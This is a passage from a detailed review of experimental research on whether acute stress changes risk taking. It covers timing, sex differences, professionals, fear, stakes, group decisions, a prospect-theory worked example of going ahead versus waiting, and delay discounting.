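| 28 minutes | Riskier, not significant | – | – |
| 45 minutes | – | No clear difference | – |

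Timing alone does not explain the conflicting results, because in experiments run at similar delays soon after stress, one team found riskier choices and the other two found safer ones.

Bendahan's team attributes their disagreement with Pabst's team to the tasks. Pabst's dice game mixed gains with losses and showed the result of every throw, while Bendahan's question involved only gains and gave no feedback. Bendahan's team cites Porcelli and Delgado's cold-water experiment as further evidence that including losses makes stressed people more cautious, but elsewhere in the same discussion they list it among those that found less caution soon after stress. Porcelli and Delgado actually found more caution with gains and less with losses.

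Mulay's result is a bigger problem for this explanation, because the participants' choices also involved only gains and they still became slightly more cautious. Feedback could still account for the difference, since Mulay's participants saw the outcome of each choice. The stressor may also matter, because doing rushed arithmetic in a scanner is very different from giving a speech to a panel. Nobody has tested either possibility by repeating one of these experiments and changing only the feedback or only the stressor.

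"Straight after stress" also means different things in different experiments. It meant two minutes after the stressor began for the cold-water volunteers, about five minutes for Mulay's participants, 18 for one of Pabst's groups, and about half an hour in Buckert's experiment, which had a longer procedure. Cortisol rises considerably over that time, so experimenters who count from the end of a stressor may be studying a different hormonal state from those who count from the beginning.

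The evidence is more consistent around the time of the cortisol peak. Parslow and Rose tested people at about that time and found no clear change in risk taking, consistent with the results from Bendahan's later groups. Pabst's riskier group at 28 minutes was far smaller and did not differ significantly from its controls. Buckert's cortisol responders took more risks, but the stressed group as a whole did not. If high cortisol generally made people take many more risks, the larger experiments should have shown it.

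Sokol-Hessner's null result is less informative about timing because his participants kept making choices for more than 20 minutes. If stress made them more cautious at first and bolder later, or the reverse, the two changes could have cancelled out in the average. Bendahan's team raises the same objection to another null result, from a study that averaged choices made between 15 and 30 minutes after stress began.

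Cortisol could still have slower effects after the first hour, when it begins to change which genes are active in brain cells. Only Yamakawa and colleagues have run a stress experiment on gains and losses at such a delay. They found slightly more caution two hours after the stressor, but only in one kind of choice and among 26 men. In Kandasamy's study, a week of hydrocortisone also made people more cautious, but the drug kept cortisol high for days, so this is weak evidence about someone whose cortisol has risen once and returned to normal.

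## Do men and women respond differently?

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether stress affects risk taking differently in men and women. A popular claim, which goes back largely to an experiment with 45 people, is that stress makes men bolder and women more cautious. If so, an experiment with a mixed group could miss both effects. Some later experiments support the claim, but others found that stress made men more cautious or found no difference between the sexes.

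### Balloons after ice water

Lighthall, Mather and Gorlick (2009), in *Acute Stress Increases Sex Differences in Risk Seeking*, had young adults hold a hand in either ice-cold or room-temperature water for three minutes. Fifteen minutes later, they played the balloon task with 30 balloons. Each pump added five cents of imaginary money, and each balloon was equally likely to burst on any pump from the first to the 128th.

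The table shows the average number of pumps on balloons that didn't burst. Each group had 11 people, except the unstressed women's group, which had 12.

| | Room-temperature water | Ice water | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 42.78 | 48.15 | +5.37 |
| Women | 39.34 | 32.45 | −6.89 |

With men and women combined, stress had no significant effect (p = 0.76). All four groups stopped well short of the roughly 64 pumps that would have earned the most on average, so the stressed men's greater risk taking would have raised their earnings and the stressed women's caution would have lowered theirs.

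### What counts as a sex difference

Showing that stress affects men and women differently requires a test of interaction, as it does for gains and losses. In the balloon experiment, the men's change under stress minus the women's was 12.26 pumps. If stress affected both sexes alike, a difference that large would appear only about 2% of the time, so the interaction is statistically significant.

The effects within each sex are less certain. Lighthall and colleagues write that stressed men took significantly more risk than unstressed men, and stressed women significantly less than unstressed women. But the confidence intervals they cite overlap for both sexes, and their margins of error imply p-values of about 0.14 for the men and 0.06 for the women. The data suggest that stress affected the sexes differently, but they don't clearly show that it made men take more risk.

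Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that the sexes differ because an effect is significant in one but not the other. Suppose stress makes 80 men more cautious by 0.5 standard deviations and 66 women more cautious by 0.3, with half of each sex stressed. Only the effect in men is significant. But the difference between the two effects is only 0.2, with a margin of error of about 0.65, so the results are compatible with identical effects in men and women.

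Sex differences in the effect of stress are hard to detect because their margin of error is twice as wide as that of the overall effect, so estimating them as precisely takes four times as many people. If stress raised risk taking by 0.2 standard deviations in men and lowered it by the same amount in women, an experiment would need about 1,050 people to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The balloon experiment had 45 people, so the difference had to exceed about 1.2 standard deviations to be significant. If there is a real difference, the experiment's estimate of it is probably too large.

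### Is cortisol responsible?

In the balloon experiment, cortisol might explain the women's caution but not the men's boldness. Ice water raised the women's cortisol by 0.23 micrograms per decilitre. The men's rose by 0.05, almost the same as the 0.03 among men who had used room-temperature water. Women whose cortisol rose more pumped the balloon less (r = −0.43), but the men showed no such relationship.

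Lighthall and colleagues suggest an evolutionary explanation. Fighting or fleeing might have helped men under threat, while women caring for young children might have done better to avoid danger and seek support. The researchers suspect that testosterone and oxytocin, a hormone involved in social bonding, matter more than cortisol, but they measured neither testosterone nor oxytocin.

Also in 2009, van den Bos, Harteveld and Stoop compared cortisol with performance on the Iowa Gambling Task, where the riskier decks lose money over time. As Dreyer and colleagues describe the results, men with large cortisol rises chose more riskily than unstressed men. Women chose most safely when their cortisol rose moderately, and more riskily when it rose very little or a great deal.

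Dreyer and colleagues used almost the same procedure and found that men with large cortisol rises made safer choices, not riskier ones. These men's cortisol had risen by about 11.9 nanomoles per litre, compared with about 8.5 in the earlier experiment. The team suggested that men may become bolder with a moderate rise and more cautious with a very large one, but they proposed this after seeing the results, and only ten men had large rises.

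The labels "high responder" and "low responder" can also be misleading, because Dreyer and colleagues divided the stressed men and women separately, at the midpoint for each sex. The dividing line was a cortisol rise of 4.9 nanomoles per litre for men and 1.65 for women, so a woman whose cortisol rose by 2 counted as a high responder, while a man whose cortisol rose by 4 counted as a low one.

Their chatroom results show how men and women can differ without responding differently to stress. Women's odds of agreeing to meet a stranger were about a third of men's. Stressed people with small cortisol rises were more willing to meet, but this increase did not differ detectably between men and women (p = 0.88). On the Iowa task, the team found no sex difference in performance or in how performance varied with cortisol.

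Giving people cortisol avoids some of these problems, because researchers choose the dose. Kluen and colleagues reported in 2017 that a dose of cortisol increased risk taking in men but not in women. This supports the idea that cortisol can make men bolder, but it can't explain the balloon experiment, where the men's cortisol hardly changed. It also doesn't support the claim that stress makes women more cautious. In the trial by Kandasamy and colleagues, where exposure was much longer, at a week, cortisol changed how men but not women weighed probabilities.

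### Men who became more cautious

*Risk preferences under acute stress* (Cahlíková and Cingl, 2016) provides the clearest evidence against the popular pattern. Participants completed either the group version of the Trier test or a calm version of the same tasks. About 15 minutes after it ended, they made ten choices between a sure amount, which rose from one choice to the next, and a coin toss for roughly €5 or nothing. The odds were stated, so participants had nothing to learn. The researchers excluded five people who gave inconsistent answers, leaving 80 men and 66 women.

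Stress made the men more cautious. It lowered the sure amount they regarded as equal to the coin toss, moving it 69% of the way to the amount for unstressed women. Stress narrowed the gap between the sexes in this experiment, whereas it widened the gap in the balloon experiment.

The researchers also estimated the effect on men whose bodies responded to the stressor, which came to 89% of the usual difference. To keep the benefit of random assignment, they scaled up the effect of assigning men to the stressful version to allow for those whose cortisol did not respond as intended. The 69% and 89% therefore reflect much the same evidence.

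That evidence is fairly weak. The first estimate was significant only at the 10% level, and both relied on adjustments for age and personality. Women also became more cautious, but the effect was smaller and not significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence against stress making men bolder than for a difference between the sexes.

Experiments on competition also fail to show that stress makes men bolder. In *Acute Stress Decreases Competitiveness Among Men*, Esopo, Haushofer and colleagues (2019) had 434 men do the cold-water test or a control task, then choose between a fixed rate per piece of work and pay that depended on a competition. Stress reduced the share who entered the competition by 8 percentage points. In another experiment, Cahlíková, Cingl and Levely found that stress made people less willing to compete overall. Entering a competition is a gamble, but people may also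 avoid it because they doubt their ability or dislike being compared with others.

Dreyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Starcke's team in which the Trier test increased risk taking in women but not in men. Participants managed a simulated waste-water plant, choosing between risky options with high rewards and safer ones with lower rewards.

### Betting that someone else will buy

The experiment that most resembles the popular pattern is in *Financial Speculations, Stress, and Gender* (Cingl and Zajíček, 2017), which tested 208 people in a financial bubble game. Three traders can buy a worthless asset in turn. Buying costs 3 units. A trader who then sells to the next person receives 10, and one who can't sell is left with nothing. The price rises tenfold with each sale, so a high price means there may be no buyer left.

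A risk-neutral trader should buy if the chance of selling is above 30%. But that chance depends partly on whether other people are willing to buy, so the decision involves guessing their behaviour as well as accepting risk.

Stress had no overall effect on speculation, but stressed men speculated more than unstressed men, and stressed women speculated less than unstressed women by about the same amount. Cortisol had risen by 112% on average in the stressed group and fallen by 15% in the control group.

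The researchers then replaced the two other traders with a computer and told participants the exact probabilities behind its decisions. In this version, stress had no effect, and men and women did not differ with or without it. Stress therefore seems to have changed people's willingness to bet on what others would do rather than their attitude to known odds. Participants' predictions of what others would do changed only a little, so the researchers concluded that stress had altered how much people liked speculating.

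The mix of men and women in a session also seems to have mattered. Stressed women speculated much less than unstressed women in all-female sessions, but not in sessions that were half male. The mixed sessions included only about 32 women, half of them stressed, so the researchers could easily have missed an effect there. But if the difference is real, a woman's response to stress may depend on who else is playing, so a general rule about women would be misleading.

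### The same stressor, a different response

The same procedure may not cause the same stress in men and women. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (2024), a meta-analysis, cites evidence that women report more stress after the Trier test while men's cortisol rises more. *Uncertain Drop vs. Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor* (2026) describes conflicting results, including a study in which women had the larger cortisol response. If one sex has a stronger stress response in a particular experiment, a difference in risk taking might reflect that difference in stress, even if men and women react to a given amount of stress in the same way.

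The menstrual cycle and hormonal contraceptives complicate the comparison further. Women's cortisol is most like men's in the luteal phase, roughly the 12 days before a period. Contraceptive pills that contain oestrogen increase a protein that binds cortisol in the blood, so less cortisol is free to act on the body or pass into saliva. A woman taking one of these pills may therefore show only a small rise in salivary cortisol even when she finds the test very stressful.

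Researchers have handled women's use of hormonal contraceptives in different ways. Lighthall and colleagues excluded women who were using them. Dreyer and colleagues did too, and also scheduled women's sessions for the luteal phase. Cahlíková and Cingl recruited 70 women, including 26 who were taking the pill, and divided those 26 evenly between the stress and control groups. The even split kept the comparison among women fair, but including women on the pill may have lowered the stressed women's average cortisol and so helped to make the effect look weaker in women than in men.

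Men and women might also interpret the same stressor differently. *Stress awareness and decision-making under uncertainty* (2025) notes that the studies reporting sex differences used stressors that participants were aware of. Pighin and colleagues had earlier lowered the oxygen in the air slightly without participants noticing, and found no sex difference in the balloon task. That result would fit this explanation, but the 2025 paper reports gender-specific effects of mild oxygen shortage on the Iowa task.

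### A change in loss aversion

*Acute stress differentially influences risky decision-making processes by sex*, a 2025 study led by Grant Shields, used prospect theory to examine what changes when people take more risks under stress. Its 147 participants made hypothetical financial decisions, according to the University of Arkansas' *People Make Riskier Choices When Stressed, and Here's Why*. The researchers separated four influences on each choice: loss aversion, risk aversion, the way people weigh probabilities, and randomness.

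Stressed people made riskier choices, mainly because they became less loss averse, and stress affected men's decisions more than women's. The university also states that under stress, women better predicted the outcome of a decision, while men better understood its consequences. In the model, this presumably means that women weighed probabilities more accurately and men valued amounts of money more accurately. The university gives no estimates for either sex, so its account doesn't show how large the differences were.

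Lower loss aversion would affect only some decisions. A person with the average values from the coin-toss experiment by Sokol-Hessner and colleagues would accept an even chance of winning $100 if the possible loss was no more than about $42. If stress reduced loss aversion (λ) from 2.22 to 1.8, the limit would rise to about $53. But choices between gains alone, like those in the experiment by Parslow and Rose, would stay the same, so their null result doesn't contradict the Arkansas finding.

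Sokol-Hessner and colleagues' finding of almost no change in loss aversion is harder to reconcile with it. Their participants played for real money, so the results may disagree because stress makes people less careful with imaginary losses. No experiment has tested this by comparing real and imaginary losses under stress.

### Is the pattern established?

Side by side, the main results do not add up to a general rule:

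| Experiment | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Lighthall and colleagues, balloons | Bolder | More cautious |
| Van den Bos, Harteveld and Stoop, Iowa task | Riskier when cortisol rose a lot | Safest when cortisol rose moderately |
| Cahlíková and Cingl, coin toss or sure amount | More cautious | More cautious, not significant |
| Cingl and Zajíček, betting on other traders | Bolder | More cautious, but not in mixed sessions |
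| Cingl and Zajíček, known odds | No change | No change |
| Kluen and colleagues, dose of cortisol | Bolder | No change |
| Dreyer and colleagues, chatroom | Bolder when cortisol rose little | The same |
| Dreyer and colleagues, Iowa task | Safer when cortisol rose a lot | The same |
| University of Arkansas, hypothetical choices | Larger effect, towards risk | Smaller effect |

Starcke and Brand's meta-analysis also doesn't settle whether men and women respond differently. Across all 32 datasets, sex did not significantly change the effect of stress. In the experiments with social stressors such as the Trier test, men took more risks under stress and women took fewer, which is the popular view, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). This result is a reason to keep testing the idea, but it is one of several subgroup analyses, and it compares experiments that also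 differed in other ways.

The number of papers in favour can make the pattern look better supported than it is. Dreyer and colleagues cite eight such papers, but five come from two research groups, and one of those five is a review. Lighthall and colleagues acknowledge that another of the eight, on the Iowa task, found only a non-significant trend.

Errors could also produce an apparent sex difference. *The gender gap in risk-taking disappears when economists account for guessing* (Petrova, 2026) describes a large study of children in which boys and girls no longer differed in risk taking once economists allowed for mistakes and guesses. The same may not hold for adults, but errors would matter here if stress made one sex choose more erratically than the other.

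The evidence therefore does not establish that stress generally makes men bolder and women more cautious. This pattern may hold in some settings, particularly where people have to learn the odds or guess what others will do. For simple gambles with stated odds, the better evidence shows either no change or more caution in men.

### From an average to one person

Even a well-established average would be of little help in predicting how a particular man or woman responds. If the balloon results were exactly right, a randomly chosen stressed man would pump more than a randomly chosen unstressed man only about 67% of the time. With a smaller, more realistic effect, that figure would be close to the 50% expected if stress had no effect.

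Those percentages compare different people, so they don't show how often stress makes a given man bolder. An average increase of five pumps could mean that every man pumps five more times, or that half pump 15 more times and the other half pump five fewer. To tell these apart, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly with and without stress, because one person's choices also vary from day to day for other reasons.

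Other characteristics may matter as much as sex. Cingl and Zajíček cite an experiment in which stress made people with low trait anxiety (a lasting tendency to worry) more confident in competition and made anxious people less confident. In their own unpublished measurements, traders at a large Czech energy company had trait anxiety about 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations lower than students did.

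## Do the results carry over to experienced people and larger stakes?

Most participants in these experiments were students in their twenties. They chose alone, for small sums, usually with the odds stated, and their stress came from a speech or cold water unrelated to the choice. A hospital director deciding whether to close wards during an epidemic is older and better trained, has to guess the odds, consults colleagues, and finds the decision itself stressful. Some research addresses each of these differences, though little of it involves stressed participants.

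### Do professionals ignore the wording?

Experience does not seem to protect people from framing effects. In *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, Mayiwar (2025) gave 1,337 working people in Norway new versions of the disease problem. Three of the four experiments used decisions from the participants' own field. Everyone answered both a gain and a loss version, in random order, on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the safe plan) to 9 (strongly prefer the risky one).

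| Participants | Number | Decision | Average with gains wording | Average with losses wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advisers at a trade union | 271 | Pension investment | 3.16 | 3.48 |
| Mostly leaders in local government | 237 | Layoffs | 4.30 | 4.70 |
| Mostly leaders at a hospital | 239 | Layoffs | 4.11 | 4.44 |
| Employees and leaders from many organisations | 590 | Salary negotiation | 3.28 | 3.61 |

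The losses wording made all four groups more willing to take the risk, but only by 0.3 to 0.4 points, less than a fifth of the typical spread between people. On average they still leaned towards the safe plan, whereas in the original disease problem most people given the losses wording chose the gamble. Mayiwar's participants saw both versions and may have noticed that they matched, so this difference doesn't show that professionals are harder to sway.

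The published Bayes factors for a framing effect make the evidence look weaker than it is. They range from 0.43 to 1.74, even though the p-value in the largest experiment is below 0.001. Treating each person's two answers as if they came from different people produces figures like these. A rough calculation that pairs the answers gives a Bayes factor in the thousands for the largest experiment, but the result for the financial advisers remains inconclusive.

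About half of the participants decided for a client or colleague, as people usually do in serious decisions. They did not take consistently more or less risk than people deciding for themselves, and the wording affected both groups about equally. The experiments were too small to rule out a modest difference.

All of the choices were hypothetical, and nobody was exposed to a stressor. Participants rated their arousal at about 3 to 4.5 out of 9 on average. The experiments therefore show that wording can sway calm professionals, but not whether stress would make them easier to sway.

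### Older people and unknown odds

*Effects of stress on economic decision-making* (Delaney, Fink and Harmon, 2014) reports an experiment with 97 people aged 50 and over at a Harvard laboratory. Most attended two sessions, two days apart. In each session, participants chose between lotteries paying $2.50 to $50, both before and after a break. During the break they put both feet in ice water, took mental tests that got harder until they failed, or did neither.

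Neither stressor significantly changed risk aversion. The paper's abstract reports this as "no effect", but the estimates are too imprecise to show that. The 95% interval for ice water runs from a fall in risk aversion of about 0.4 standard deviations to a rise of about 0.6. The estimates are imprecise partly because only 23 of the 187 sessions had no stressor, for comparison. The stressors were also weak. Ice water raised systolic blood pressure by about 11 points but not cortisol, and the mental tests significantly raised neither. The experiment gives no sign that older people respond differently from students, but it could easily have missed a difference.

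A second task is more relevant to decisions in which nobody knows the odds. Participants chose between a sure amount and a lottery whose prizes and probabilities they could learn only by pressing a button to see sample results. Samples were free and unlimited, and participants took about six on average. Both stressors reduced the number of samples by about a fifth, though only the effect of ice water was statistically significant at the usual level. Participants with higher cortisol took more samples, so cortisol is unlikely to explain the drop.

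Taking fewer samples can change how risky a gamble looks to people without changing their attitude to risk. One lottery paid $22.50 four times out of five and $2.50 otherwise, and the alternative was a sure $20. The chance of never seeing the $2.50 result is 26% with six samples and 33% with five, so less sampling would make this lottery look safer than it is. In another lottery the rare result was a $25 prize, so less sampling would make that gamble look worse. Delaney and colleagues don't report whether the stressed participants' final choices changed.

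The stressed participants also demanded a larger reward for waiting, but a later meta-analysis, *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting*, found no such effect overall.

### Hard problems against the clock

Real decisions are often hard to work out, even when they don't involve chance. *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (Doroc, Yadav and Murawski, 2025) reports a study at the University of Melbourne in which 42 people, mostly students, took the Trier test on one day and a calm version on another. After each, they solved 72 packing problems.

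Each problem showed eight items with different weights and values. Participants had to say whether any combination would reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. Eight items allow 256 combinations, too many to check one by one in 40 seconds. Every problem had a right answer, worth 70 Australian cents, so a participant's willingness to take risks could not affect the score.

The main analysis covered the 27 cortisol responders, who got 79.5% of the problems right across both days. On the 36% of problems where they used the full 40 seconds, their accuracy was 5.7 percentage points lower after stress than after the calm version (p = 0.017). On the rest, the difference was about one point and not significant.

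When time ran out, stressed participants were more likely to answer that no combination would work. This helped them when "no" was the right answer but badly hurt their accuracy on "yes" problems, where a combination did work. They got 83% of the "yes" problems right when they had time to spare and 57% when they ran out, close to the 50% expected from guessing, according to the team's own summary, *How does stress affect decision making?* (Open Forum, 2026). The paper's figures imply that when they weren't stressed, running out of time lowered their accuracy on those problems by only about seven percentage points.

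The team expected stress to do the most harm on the hardest problems. They found no clear sign of this among the responders, but they noticed how often people had run out of time, so they examined stress combined with time pressure. They had not preregistered the study, and they describe this analysis as exploratory. They have since begun follow-up experiments.

The time limit was also the same on both days, so the researchers never varied time pressure. They compared problems on which people happened to run out of time with problems on which they didn't, and these may differ in other ways. The evidence that stress did more harm when time ran out is strong when the team measures stress by the size of each person's cortisol rise (p = 0.002). But the difference between the 5.7-point drop and the one-point drop is not significant on its own (p is about 0.10, calculated from the published statistics).

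Stress appeared to harm mainly the people who had scored above the median on the calm day, but this is not good evidence that stress affects skilled people more. Some of the high scorers will have done well that day by luck and would have done worse on the other day even without stress.

### Fear of the decision itself

Both a speech test and a grave decision can be frightening. Fear and acute stress often occur together, but Hengen and Alpers (2021), in *Stress Makes the Difference*, write that stress typically increases risk taking while anxiety often reduces it.

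The main evidence on fear is a meta-analysis by Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020), *The influence of fear on risk taking*, which covers 68 samples and 9,544 people. More fear or anxiety was associated with taking less risk or judging risks to be greater, with an average correlation of r = 0.22. That corresponds to a d of about 0.45. For stress, Starcke and Brand found a smaller effect in the opposite direction, with a d of 0.17.

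The comparison is less striking when limited to experiments. Much of the fear research compares anxious people with calmer ones, who may differ in other ways. When researchers induced fear, for example with pictures, music or memories, the average effect was about 0.15, or a d of 0.3. Only one of those results came from the threat of being judged by others, as in the Trier test.

Results also varied widely, from r = −0.52 (much more risk taking with fear) to 0.84 (much less). Caution was no greater in studies that produced more fear, so we can't assume that a terrifying decision will make people very cautious. Only five results came from choices framed as losses. They averaged −0.05, compared with 0.23 for choices framed as gains. The difference was not significant, but a significant difference was unlikely with so few results.

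Different unpleasant feelings may also affect risk taking differently. *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty*, a 2022 meta-analysis of 28 experiments, tested the theory that an emotion's effect depends on how certain and in control it makes people feel. On this theory, fear makes people cautious because they feel uncertain and powerless, while anger makes them bolder because they feel sure of themselves. The results partly supported the theory. Giving a stressful speech might frighten one person and anger another, which could help explain why the average effect of stress is so small.

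A more basic limitation is that Wake and colleagues deliberately studied fear that had nothing to do with the choice, an example of what psychologists call incidental emotion. If a horror film makes someone turn down a good bet, the fear has misled them, because the film has no bearing on the bet. Fear about the decision itself, called integral emotion, can be informative. A director may be afraid because she has noticed how badly a plan could end, and her fear should ease if someone makes the plan safer.

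The effect of integral fear also depends on what the person fears. Wake and colleagues give the example of breast cancer screening, where people may fear the pain of the examination, the uncertainty of not knowing, or the disease. These fears can lead someone to book an appointment or to avoid one. The r of 0.22 is an average for incidental fear and can't predict which fear will have the stronger effect, so it is poor evidence about someone who is afraid of both acting and not acting.

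### How much do the stakes matter?

Researchers can't ethically put someone's livelihood at risk, so even their real-money experiments involve modest sums, and participants usually lose only money that the researchers gave them. It is tempting to assume that the results would be the same with more money. The value formula from prospect theory makes exactly that assumption. If every amount is multiplied by k, then:

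v(kx) = (kx)^ρ = k^ρ × v(x)

When every payoff is multiplied by the same number, the formula multiplies every option's value by the same factor, so the preferred option never changes. It predicts that someone with ρ at 0.92, who would choose a coin toss for $100 over a sure $40, would also choose a coin toss for $100 million over a sure $40 million. Few people would make that choice. The formula may describe small gambles well, but it is a poor guide to enormous ones. A finding that stress leaves ρ unchanged at small stakes is a poor guide to them too.

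Evidence on whether real money matters is mixed. Wake and colleagues found that fear was more strongly linked to caution when choices had tangible rewards (r = 0.31) than when they didn't (r = 0.14). The 2022 meta-analysis of emotions found no such difference, though limited samples may have hidden one. Both meta-analyses compare separate studies that differ in more than their rewards. Neither they nor the study of cortisol in City traders can show what happens when stakes rise from tens of dollars to millions.

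### Deciding with other people

Committees, boards and crews make many of the most serious decisions. Some experiments stressed people in groups, but each participant then chose alone. A search of PubMed, a database of medical research, found no experiment in which a stressed group made a risky choice together.

The nearest study is an experiment by Driskell and Salas (1991), *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, with 78 male trainees at a US Navy technical school. Each trainee saw his partner on a screen. The partner was actually a recording of a man introduced as either a lieutenant, who outranked the trainee, or a seaman, who ranked below him. The pair had to judge which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white. The trainee gave an answer, saw his partner's and then made a final choice. The researchers chose patterns with no clear right answer and rigged most of the partner's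 answers to disagree with the trainee's.

To cause stress, the experimenters told half the trainees that tear gas would enter the room during the task, and that only the trainee's own final score would count for the team. They did not release any gas. The table shows how often trainees kept their own answer after a disagreement.

| Trainee's rank compared with partner's | Without stress | With stress |
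|---|---|---|
| Lower | 57% | 41% |
| Higher | 73% | 60% |

Under stress, both the subordinates and the men who outranked their partners deferred more. Many organisational researchers had expected stress to concentrate authority at the top, with subordinates deferring more and leaders listening less. Driskell and Salas see the increased deference in both groups as greater openness to other people's information.

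It's unclear whether that openness would help a real group. The trainees had no good reason to trust either answer, and they lost nothing by changing their minds. Deference can be dangerous in a cockpit. Driskell and Salas describe a flight simulator study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach, and a quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer didn't take over. A stressed group that defers more could become bolder or more cautious, depending on whose opinion the others adopt.

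## Which way would stress push a choice between going ahead and waiting?

Many serious decisions are a choice between taking a step now that might end in disaster and waiting, which has a known downside. Prospect theory predicts different choices depending on what people count as a loss and how they weigh small probabilities, so the same effect of stress could push two people in opposite directions. Stress that makes people bolder therefore won't always lead them to go ahead, and stress that makes them more cautious won't always lead them to wait.

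### A worked example

Suppose that waiting costs a sure 50, in millions of dollars, say. Going ahead costs nothing 95% of the time and 1,000 the other 5%, so both options lose 50 on average. A person who measures from today's position sees two losses. With ρ at 0.92, the value formula gives their size:

Waiting: 50^0.92 ≈ 36.6

Going ahead: 0.05 × 1,000^0.92 ≈ 28.8

Going ahead looks better. (Loss aversion would multiply both numbers equally, so it makes no difference here.) But this person treats a 5% chance as exactly 5%, and most people give small probabilities too much weight. Tversky and Kahneman's formula for losses turns 5% into about 11%:

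Going ahead: 0.111 × 1,000^0.92 ≈ 64

Waiting now looks much better. Someone who weighs probabilities this way would go ahead only if they thought the chance of disaster was below about 2%.

The same choice can also be described by what the person keeps. If they start with 1,000 and count gains from zero, waiting keeps 950 for certain, and going ahead offers a 95% chance of keeping all 1,000. If they weight the probabilities accurately, waiting is now slightly ahead, at about 549 against 547. If they give 95% a weight of 0.79, as Tversky and Kahneman's students did, waiting is well ahead, at 549 against 456.

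The table shows the most each person would give up for certain to avoid the risk. Since waiting costs 50, anyone who would give up more than 50 waits.

| Description of waiting | Accurate probabilities | Distorted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Losing 50 | 39 | 92 |
| Keeping 950 of 1,000 | 54 | 223 |

Only the person in the top left goes ahead. Changing the wording reverses the choice of someone who weighs the odds accurately. A person who distorts the odds waits under both wordings, but prefers waiting more strongly when it is described as keeping something.

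People may also see waiting as neither a gain nor a loss. Going ahead then offers a 95% chance of gaining 50 and a 5% chance of losing 950, so loss aversion now matters. With accurate probabilities, the possible gain is worth about 35. The possible loss counts for about 27 without loss aversion and 61 with it (λ = 2.22), so the person waits. They would go ahead only if λ were below about 1.27.

These numbers show only the direction of each effect, because the formula is a poor guide to enormous stakes.

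### What each finding on stress would predict

The experiments on stress lead to conflicting predictions for this choice:

| If stress has this effect | Waiting described as losing 50 | Waiting described as keeping 950 |
|---|---|---|
| More caution with gains, more risk with losses (Porcelli and Delgado) | Towards going ahead | Towards waiting |
| More caution with losses (Pabst and colleagues) | Towards waiting | No change |
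| More caution with gains (Yamakawa and colleagues) | No change | Towards waiting |
| More risk with gains (Buckert's cortisol responders) | No change | Towards going ahead |
| Less loss aversion (University of Arkansas) | No change | No change |
| More choice noise | Towards an even split | Towards an even split |
| No effect on risk taking | No change | No change |

Porcelli and Delgado's result seems to imply that stress favours going ahead whenever people see waiting as a loss. In the formula, this would appear as a lower ρ. But for someone who treats a 5% chance as 11%, ρ would have to fall from 0.92 to about 0.73 before going ahead looked better. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues found no change in ρ under stress, and their interval ruled out a fall below about 0.87.

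Yu's theory that stress strengthens automatic reactions could predict the opposite. Porcelli and Delgado's volunteers chose between a likely loss and a fairly unlikely one, and the riskier gamble still had a 20% chance of losing. With only a 5% chance of a loss, most people are cautious even when calm. If stress strengthened that caution, it would favour waiting.

The losses version of Pabst's dice game is the closest match to the worked example. Stressed players in that game made fewer of the bets with rarer but larger losses. This suggests that stress would push people toward waiting, though those bets were also worse on average.

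Less loss aversion would matter only to people who see waiting as neither a gain nor a loss. Even if their λ fell from 2.22 to 1.8, they would still wait, because the possible loss would weigh about 49 against 35 for the gain.

More randomness in people's choices would make a group look bolder if most of its members would wait when calm, and more cautious if most would go ahead.

### When waiting is also a gamble

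So far, waiting has meant a fixed loss. In a race, waiting may also risk catastrophe, because a less careful rival could go first. Suppose someone who waits loses 50 and also faces a small chance of losing another 1,000 because of the rival's mistake.

This quickly changes the choice for someone who distorts probabilities. If the rival has a 1% chance of causing the disaster, waiting still looks better than going ahead, at about 59 against 64, but at 2% it looks worse, at about 72. The person exaggerates small chances whether waiting or going ahead, so even a small risk from the rival can cancel most of the appeal of waiting.

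The calculation assumes that going ahead removes the danger from the rival. If the rival will take the same risk regardless, going ahead may only add a second chance of disaster. The important quantity is how much waiting changes the total danger, which depends on how rivals respond.

When both options are gambles, it is also unclear which one counts as taking a risk. Knowing that stress makes people take more risks is then little help in predicting what they will choose, especially when nobody knows the odds of either gamble. Buckert and colleagues found that stress did not change how willing people were to choose a gamble with hidden odds over one with known odds.

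### How strong would the push be?

Even if stress makes people bolder, the effect is probably small. The average effect in Starcke and Brand's meta-analysis was d = 0.17. If calm people were evenly split between going ahead and waiting, an effect of that size would raise the share going ahead to about 57%. For tasks where risk wasn't a losing strategy, the average was only 0.01. The worked example is like those tasks because both options lose the same amount on average, and an effect of 0.01 would leave the split almost exactly even.

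By comparison, changing the wording of the disease problem raised the share choosing the gamble from 28% to 78%. That effect is about eight times as large as the effect of stress (about 1.36 on the same scale).

The disease problem is an extreme case, though. Among Mayiwar's professionals, wording had an effect only about as large as the average effect of stress. So wording can matter far more than stress seems to, but it doesn't always.

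### Patience and regret

Stress could also affect go-or-wait choices without changing how people feel about risk. For example, it might make them impatient. Researchers measure impatience by offering a smaller payment now or a larger one later, and they often describe the answers with this formula:

value now = A / (1 + kD)

A is the amount, D is the delay and k measures impatience. If k is 0.25 per month, €40 in a month is worth €32 today, so the person would turn down €20 now and wait. At any k above 1, they would take the €20.

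*No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* pooled 11 studies with 1,097 people. Stressed people were slightly more impatient on average (0.18 standard deviations), but the 95% interval ran from 0.57 towards impatience to 0.20 towards patience. Much of the difference came from one cold-water experiment with 60 people. Without that experiment, the average was 0.03, and the interval ruled out a shift towards impatience of more than about 0.17.

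The individual results varied more than chance would explain, and the largest study, with 278 people in Kenya, did find more impatience. But an experiment that tested 142 men either right after stress or 20 minutes later found no effect at either time. The meta-analysis also mentions a study of how long people kept waiting for a reward, and stress made no difference there either.

This is decent evidence that stress doesn't generally make people take money sooner. It is less informative about waiting in a race, because the participants knew how much they would receive and when. A company that postpones a launch may not know how long its safety checks will take or what its competitors will do in the meantime.

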